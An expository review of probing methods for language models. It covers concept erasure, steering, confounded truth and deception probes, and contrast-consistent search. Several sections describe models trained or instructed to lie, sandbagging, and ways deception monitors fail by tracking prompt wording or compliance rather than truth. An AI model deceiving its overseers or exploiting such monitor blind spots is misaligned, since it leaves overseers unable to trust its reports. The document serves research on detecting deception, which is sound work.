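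They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well each predicted text. The table shows the results for four of them, in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also removes all linear information but ignores correlations between features. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
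|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The LEACE paper concludes that language models rely heavily on part of speech. It attributes SAL's larger effect to collateral damage and notes that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of this reliance. But the LEACE figures are probably overestimates too. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model that bad, so the repeated edits probably also produced activations that the later layers could not handle.

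### Pushing activations along a direction

Instead of removing a variable, researchers can add a direction to an activation and see whether the output changes. They have to choose between the direction of a probe's weights and the difference between the class averages. In the example with s and n, logistic regression would find the weights (1, −1), while the averages differ along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to a noun's activation imitates a real change from noun to verb. Adding (1, −1) also changes x₂, which never differs systematically between nouns and verbs.

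Which direction affects the output more depends on how later layers use x₁ and x₂, as well as on the geometry. If later layers also compute x₁ − x₂, a step along the probe's weights will change their result more than an equally long step along the encoding direction. If they use x₂ for something else, the step along the weights will disturb that computation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared directions for truth using interventions as well as accuracy. They concluded that mass-mean probes, which use the difference of averages, identified truth directions better than other linear probes. This result supports intervening along the encoding direction, at least for truth.

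*Decodability is Not Causality* found another reason to distrust the weights of a logistic regression. It trained truth probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different penalties on large weights. All of them were 98% to 100% accurate on their training data, but they relied on different features. The 30 most important features for the probe with no penalty and for the probe with the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists. The study therefore used a truth direction that does not depend on a penalty.

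### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

In that study, Gemma labelled factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways:

- by how closely a feature's direction aligned with the probe's direction
- by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift Gemma's preference between "True" and "False".

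The two rankings overlap by about 12%, which is small but well above chance (less than 1% for the top 100 features).

Removing shared features, which ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the output, flipped 13% to 27% of Gemma's answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the same output they then measured, which accounts for some of the gap. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, a smaller gap. But influence on the output cannot be the whole explanation, because the 16 features that ranked highest for influence alone flipped only 5.4%. This is probably because the effect of slightly changing a feature is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

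The probe's ranking was also flawed because it was based only on a feature's direction, not on how active the feature was. When the researchers selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. This was almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%), even though the selection did not use Gemma's output. As with Haufe and colleagues' correction, the weights were much more informative when combined with data about the activations.

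The flips did not make Gemma more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and 4 changing the other way. This imbalance arose partly because Gemma had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers were also about three times as likely to flip as "False" answers. The shared features seem to make Gemma more likely to answer "True", which is a weaker finding than showing that Gemma uses them to determine whether a statement is true.

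The study is a preprint, and its main results come from one layer of one model. Its method also depends on the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers tried the method on the model Qwen3-8B, with a probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features then hardly changed the probe's output on the original activations, so the test could not show which features mattered.

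### Readable but not steerable

A direction might also affect the output only at some stages of training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each. Logistic regression probes could already read the answers to simple tasks at the first stage (step 1,000 of 143,000), but the models' outputs took much longer to reflect them. For the largest model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

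Adding the probe's direction had a significantly different effect from adding random directions in only five of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the five, the probe's direction made the answers worse, always within the first 2,000 steps. The only significant improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two significant results.

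The results support Xun's conclusion that variables become readable, but not that they later become causal, because the probe's direction never became reliably causal at any stage. A small effect could also have gone undetected in the two largest models, where random directions typically changed the output by about 0.03, more than the largest effect of a probe's direction anywhere in the study (0.016). A later test on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

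The choice of direction may explain part of the result. Xun added the probe's weights, which may differ from the encoding direction, and used the same step length throughout the main comparison. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction was 0.038 at the first stage and 2.16 at the last, so the step was about 26 times the typical size early in training and less than half of it at the end. Pushing activations so far outside their usual range might explain why the early edits did harm. Xun did try other strengths and found no effect in the combinations where the standard step had none. Repeating the test with the difference of averages would show whether the variable itself has no effect or only the probe's weights have none.

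Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found almost the opposite order in two of the same models. They measured how much of the prediction loss's sensitivity lay in the directions that probes use, after subtracting the result for a control task. This amount first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 9 of 12 properties in Pythia 1B and 11 of 12 in Pythia 410M. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues did not edit any activations and looked at ordinary next-token prediction. Their measure, like the sensitivity ranking in Gemma, describes the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of a larger edit.

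## Which variable does a supervised probe learn when several fit its labels?

Removing or adding a direction can show whether a network uses it, but not which variable it represents. The training labels can't show this either if two variables agree on every example. Suppose an analyst labels 1,000 activations by whether a statement is true, and a confound has the same value as truth in all 1,000. Labelling by the confound would give the same labels, so training to lower the average of −log P(correct label) would produce exactly the same probe. Adding more examples where the two variables agree would not change this.

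### A game with an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu built a game that separates two such variables. A prompt tells a language model that a secret bit is 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so each trial has two possible labels:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
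|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels whether they come from the true bit or the prescribed answer, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them always sum to one if ties count as half. For example, ten rival trials with a true bit of 1 and ten with a true bit of 0 make 100 pairs. If the trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in 26 of those pairs and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.26 for the true bit and 0.74 for the prescribed answer, because the other trial in each pair is then the positive example.

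An analyst who calls this a truth probe might read 0.26 as evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The same scores would look like a modest success if the analyst called it a prescribed-answer probe.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so the prescribed answer did not always correspond to the same letter. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. The prescribed answer on those trials was the lie, so the probes' average AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

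The truth was therefore still decodable. Even the AUROC of 0.006 implies this, because reversing that probe's scores would rank the rival trials almost perfectly by the true bit. An AUROC near 0.5 would be better evidence of lost information, though only along that probe's direction. The gain from 0.006 to 1.000 doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples.

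This result also shows only that the bit can be decoded. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against copying, but no model lied reliably in that version. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations had little effect, making at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

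When two variables coincide on every training example, a probe could learn either one. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a further test, Jayabahu varied the wording of an instruction that told Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, training one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and another on ally trials under a new wording. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the new wording, so ordinary validation would not have distinguished them, but their AUROCs for truth on the rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080, respectively.

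### Truth and the word "not"

Truth probes had run into this ambiguity earlier, with negation. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, few of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a language model with 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements, about half of which were true. The probes were small networks with several layers, so they were not linear. Their accuracy on scientific facts was as follows (in per cent):

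| Training statements | Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets on other topics | Original facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Original datasets on other topics | Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| All original datasets, plus negated company statements | Negated facts | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |

At 37% accuracy, the probes were wrong more often than random guessing would be. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones. They did not identify the feature.

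Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and form. The truth value τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents truth in general, and t_P represents truth with a sign that reverses under negation. The product τp is the truth value the statement would have without the "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ and p are both −1, and τp is 1 because "Paris is in France" is true. In affirmative statements τp always equals τ, so the two variables can't be distinguished using those statements alone.

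The formula also predicts how a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. The average activations of true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and a mass-mean probe uses this difference as its direction. For negated statements, the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

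If the two directions are equally long, the probe cannot separate the averages of true and false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks them in the wrong order. This would explain below-chance scores like those Levinstein and Herrmann reported, although their probes were nonlinear and were applied to a different model.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and tested them on topics left out of the training data. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction, t_G, had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

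With such balanced data, even ordinary logistic regression handled negation. It was right 94.6% of the time on new topics, against 93.9% for a classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from t_G and a direction for polarity. On 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies that the model produced in role-play scenarios, logistic regression fell to 79%, while the other classifier scored 93.8%. Balancing polarity removed one confound, but the probes could still differ in what else they relied on. Bürger and colleagues found that topic was one such source of error. After they removed both directions, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, apparently by features that correlate with truth only within that topic.

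The balance of the data may also explain why adding negated company statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. These 550 statements were only about 3% of a training set of more than 16,000, so a probe that followed τp would have made few errors in training.

### What a deception probe's labels record

Researchers often train deception probes with a pair of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version, in which one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. Researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts, then train the probe to tell which prompt preceded the reply, using the activations for all but the reply's last five tokens. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the result as a probe for the intention to deceive, but the wording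 of the prompt fits the labels equally well.

Jayabahu calculated how often such labels agree with whether the model lies. If it lies at a rate dₕ under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the rate of agreement is

½[(1 − dₕ) + d_d]

Gemma never lied under one honest instruction and lied 89% of the time under a mild deceptive one, so the labels for instruction and for lying agreed in 94.5% of trials. In a perfectly obedient model they would always agree, and no probe trained on those trials could separate lying from the instruction to lie. When researchers insert the same replies after both prompts, the proportion of false replies is equal under both (dₕ = d_d). The two labels then agree in exactly half of trials, and the instruction label contains no information about whether the reply is false.

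Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the layer, the training facts and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. The wording should matter much less if every pair isolated the same variable, so the probes probably learned different mixtures of intention, wording and other features.

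The standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374 on a test in which the model knew a fact but was under pressure to misstate it. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a probe for each kind of deception. The average AUROC was 0.797 with the best pair for each of ten test sets, compared with 0.689 for the standard pair and 0.721 for the single pair that did best on separate validation data. The 0.797 overestimates practical performance because they chose each pair by its score on that same test set. On synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance, the specialised probes often beat the standard one.

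### Eight probes and fifteen personas

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing probes flag falsehoods from a model playing a character who believes them. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, a model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

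The responses were scored in two ways. In the first, each response followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed whether the response was true. In the second, both responses followed the persona's prompt, which removed that clue.

Three further tests set truth against one confound at a time:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more probable than the true one.
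- In the belief test, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief but might or might not express it.
- In the compliance test, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives the AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are two versions of the same earlier probe.

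| Contrast in the probe's training data | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
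| Role-play with honest or deceptive replies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
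| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored reasonably well when each response followed its own prompt. When both responses followed the same prompt, the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception, in the second-to-last row, ranked every pair in the wrong order on the belief test.

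The false answer always complies in that test, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance, by the same arithmetic as in the ally game. But the probe may instead be tracking something correlated with compliance, such as how probable the answer is after the instruction. This kind of test can show that a probe is not tracking truth, but it cannot identify what the probe is tracking.

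The persona results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users would see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs fails by this standard but might suit an analyst who wants to know whether the persona is speaking sincerely. This ambiguity does not explain the failures on simple sums.

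Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived in this way.

### Text and scenery that reveal the label

A probe for a behaviour may instead detect text that mentions it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In these settings, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning may reveal the behaviour. Filtering out such text reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

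Filtering may also remove legitimate evidence, so the study also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89. These models might represent the behaviour differently from the original ones, but the filtering results support the same conclusion.

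*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed, which shows that the probes depended on those words. However, a probe left with no useful information should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe still separates the two classes well but ranks them in reverse order, so the edited texts must differ in some other way that the probe detects.

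Confounds of this kind also affect probes on image models. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of an image classifier, ResNet-50. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to separate them from other horse-free images. Averaged over all 148 objects, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate on new images, and the second probes, whose training examples included no images of the target object, were 74% accurate.

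The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap comes from the method, since the ordinary probe selected the images that trained the second one. Some shared features may also belong to the object, because a cow looks partly like a horse. The 74% still shows that high accuracy is possible without learning the object.

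Small training sets make this worse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that, with 100 training images and far more numbers than that in each activation, logistic regression could separate the images perfectly for all 148 objects. Many directions then fit the labels equally well, and which one the probe learns depends partly on the training algorithm.

### Crossing the target with the confound

The most direct remedy is a crossed design, which includes every combination of the target and the confound. For truth and negation, the dataset would contain equal numbers of true affirmative, true negated, false affirmative and false negated statements. A probe that followed τp would then be right only half the time. The analyst has to think of each confound in advance, and each additional yes-or-no confound doubles the number of combinations, so truth and three confounds require sixteen.

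The combinations need not be equally common. To train the new probe in the table, von Klinski and colleagues used ordinary affirmative and negated statements for two-thirds of the data and questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly for the rest. If true statements comply with the request in the first two-thirds, compliance still predicts 67% of the labels, but a probe that relied on it would get the last third wrong. The new probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data with those confounds in mind. The persona results are better evidence, with the new probe's AUROC never falling below 0.900 on any of the three models.

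A crossed design constrains linear probes more than nonlinear ones. In the ally game, a classifier could compute the true bit by keeping the prescribed answer for allies and reversing it for rivals. A weighted sum of the speaker and the prescribed answer cannot do this, but a probe with a hidden layer can, so that probe could succeed in all four combinations without reading a stored truth value.

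Another remedy is to pair each positive example with a matched negative, which is as similar as possible apart from the target. One probe in the table learned from honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so the prompt could not reveal the label, and its AUROC barely changed when both persona responses followed one prompt (0.906 to 0.901). Matching removed that confound, but the probe still had the lowest score on compliance, the other confound, despite having the largest training set (129,776 responses). *The Illusion of Intent* matches harmless and malicious requests by vocabulary, and training on such pairs improved results in a small pilot study.

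If retraining isn't possible, researchers can still test a finished probe on data where the variables would give different labels. Passing is only weak evidence that the probe learned the intended variable. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 when both persona responses followed the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounds remain to be found.

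In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted the directions a probe could use instead of changing its training examples. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained on those tasks reached 0.936 and 0.869. They then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and had a language model rate how likely each was to generalise. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing components using labels from the new task gave 0.929 and 0.832, so the language model's selection had left out useful components, especially for sandbagging.

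The best remedies need labelled examples of the behaviour in the situations that matter. Jayabahu points out that there may be no such examples for building a deception monitor if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving. Researchers can create examples by instructing the model to lie, but then the labels fit obeying the instruction as well as lying.

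## How does contrast-consistent search work, and why does its loss not single out truth?

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to avoid relying on human labels, which may be wrong or missing. A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. One trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters cannot detect, and more labels from the same people would not fix either problem.

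Burns and colleagues looked for a property of truth that they could use without knowing which statements are true. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one, so if a statement has a probability of 0.8, its negation should have a probability of 0.2. Their case for the method rests on the expectation that few other features in a language model behave this way.

### From questions to contrast pairs

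For the question "Are cats mammals?", the contrast pair is x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". Answering the question means deciding which text is true. The analyst records the activation φ at the last token of each text. Other tasks use other endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

The two activations differ in two main ways. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so CCS tries to remove the first by normalising the two groups separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from every "No" activation:

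φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

If one number in the activation is always 5 higher after "Yes" than after "No", normalisation removes that difference. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations but found this less important.

Normalisation can also remove information about truth. Suppose another number is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, this number averages 0 in both groups, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. If "Yes" is correct 90% of the time, the number averages 0.8 in the "Yes" group, where it becomes 0.2 for true texts and −1.8 for false ones. Its variance across both groups falls from 1 to 0.36. If "Yes" is always correct, the number becomes 0 for every text.

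Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in all their datasets, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that CCS can fail without this balance, so the method may not be fully unsupervised.

Normalisation may also remove too little. Subtracting an average removes only what the word "Yes" adds to every activation alike. If "Yes" changes the activation differently for different questions, some of its effect remains. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, doubted that this step was enough to ensure truth-like features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after the most prominent difference is removed, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

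### The loss

The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalised activation and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores sum to one. The second is the confidence term, which is small when at least one score is close to zero. Here is the loss for four pairs of scores:

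| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a score of 0.5 if the loss had only the consistency term, or a score of 0 if it had only the confidence term.

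After training, both p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and CCS predicts "Yes".

Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so training cannot determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings and reported whichever was more accurate. This choice uses the test labels and slightly inflates the method's accuracy. Random guesses on 400 questions, scored the same way, would average about 52% rather than 50%.

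They also suggested a way to determine the probe's sign without labels. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are fish" fall on opposite sides of the probe's boundary, one is true and the other false. Their conjunction, "cats are mammals and cats are fish", must be false, so the side it falls on is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this method in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. The argument holds only if the two sides already correspond to true and false, so it can't establish that they do.

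### What Burns and colleagues found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models released between 2019 and 2021. Their ten datasets covered sentiment, topics, inference, story completion and general questions. They trained each probe ten times from different starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. The averages below leave out the model T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets (accuracy in per cent):

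| Method | Needs labels to train? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | No | 62.8 |
| The model's own answers, calibrated | No | 67.2 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | Yes | 83.7 |

Calibration shifts the model's threshold so that the model gives both answers equally often. CCS scored four points higher than the calibrated answers on average, but with RoBERTa it scored lower, at 62.1% against 64.3%.

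A probe trained on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, some of which used different answer words, so it can't have learned only which answer is more common in one dataset. But a direction representing what most people would answer would transfer equally well.

In the test closest to the original motive for CCS, Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years in the United States. The calibrated accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can recover knowledge when a model's output is unreliable.

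However, no other model lost more than three points. Huben points out that we can therefore learn little from the test about how robust CCS is. Burns and colleagues also found that correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused UnifiedQA rather than made it imitate falsehoods. The result held for activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but with activations from the part that writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

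### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some feature and 0 if it does not. The feature might be whether the question mentions an animal. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Substituting these scores into the loss gives

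- consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- averaged prediction: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and it predicts h. With the animal feature, it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats fish?", and "No" to "Is 2 + 2 = 4?". A probe that answered every question correctly would have the same loss. An actual probe's scores never quite reach 0 or 1, whether it tracks truth or the animal feature.

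Their second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. It uses the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, in a form that also works for probabilities:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

This equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. Take any probe p, let f(q) be its answer to question q, and let g(q) be any other set of yes-or-no answers. Define a new probe by

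p′(x^±) = p(x^±) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

The new probe keeps both original scores on questions where f and g agree, and subtracts both from 1 where they disagree. By the theorem, it has the same loss as the original probe and answers every question q with g(q).

Suppose the original scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so that the answer is "Yes", and g requires "No". The new scores are 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version that also rewards scores near 1:

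min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

This is 0.01 both before and after the change, so the loss is 0.02 in both cases.

### Which of these probes can be linear?

The theorems let the probe be any function of the text, so they apply even if h is decided by coin tosses. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. However, they did find such probes in practice when they added distracting words or opinions to the questions.

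Whether a linear probe can express a feature depends on how the network represents it. Both members of a contrast pair contain the same question, so both activations carry the information that it mentions an animal. A probe that reads only this information gives both texts the same score, k. The loss for the pair is then (2k − 1)² + k², which is never less than 0.2, the value at k = 0.4. To get close to zero, the probe needs these scores:

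| Does the question mention an animal? | Appended answer | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High |
| Yes | No | Low |
| No | Yes | Low |
| No | No | High |

The score must be high when the first two columns match and low when they differ. This is the exclusive-or of the two conditions with its sign reversed, and the sign makes no difference for a linear probe.

As in the game with an ally and a rival, no weighted sum of the two conditions can produce these scores. Let u be 1 if the question mentions an animal and −1 if it does not, and let v be 1 for an appended "Yes" and −1 for "No". Suppose the score is αu + βv + b, where positive scores count as high. The first and last rows require α + β + b > 0 and −α − β + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two middle rows require α − β + b < 0 and −α + β + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0, a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore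 use the animal feature only if the network also represents the exclusive-or of that feature and the appended answer along some direction.

Truth is also an exclusive-or in this setting, because a completed text is true when the appended answer matches the correct one, as a commenter notes under Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. It is obvious why a language model would compute whether a text is true, but not why it would compute whether the mention of an animal matches the word "Yes".

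Marks expected that networks would not generally represent such useless combinations, and tested this on LLaMA-2-13B with statements about cities. Half the statements were negated, and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes were at most 75% accurate. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether a statement has at least one of the two features, since this gives the right answer in three of the four combinations.

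The explanation is uncertain. One commenter suggests that a network computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present, which would let a probe detect the combination. Another tried a similar test on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and reached only 75%. The evidence supports the claim that networks often represent these combinations, but not that they always do. The theorems therefore overstate how many features a linear probe can use.

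Small training sets remove some of this protection. Each LLaMA-2-13B activation has 5,120 dimensions, but 600 contrast pairs give only 1,200 activations. With so few examples relative to dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any division of the training set, as with the small image sets that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used. Testing on held-out questions would detect such a probe, but not one for an exclusive-or that the network actually represents.

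### Do the contrast pairs or the loss do the work?

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that leaves out the loss. For each question, it takes the difference between the two normalised activations:

d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

The method then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It answers "Yes" or "No" based on the sign of d's score along that direction, but again does not determine which sign means "Yes". A second variant searches for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

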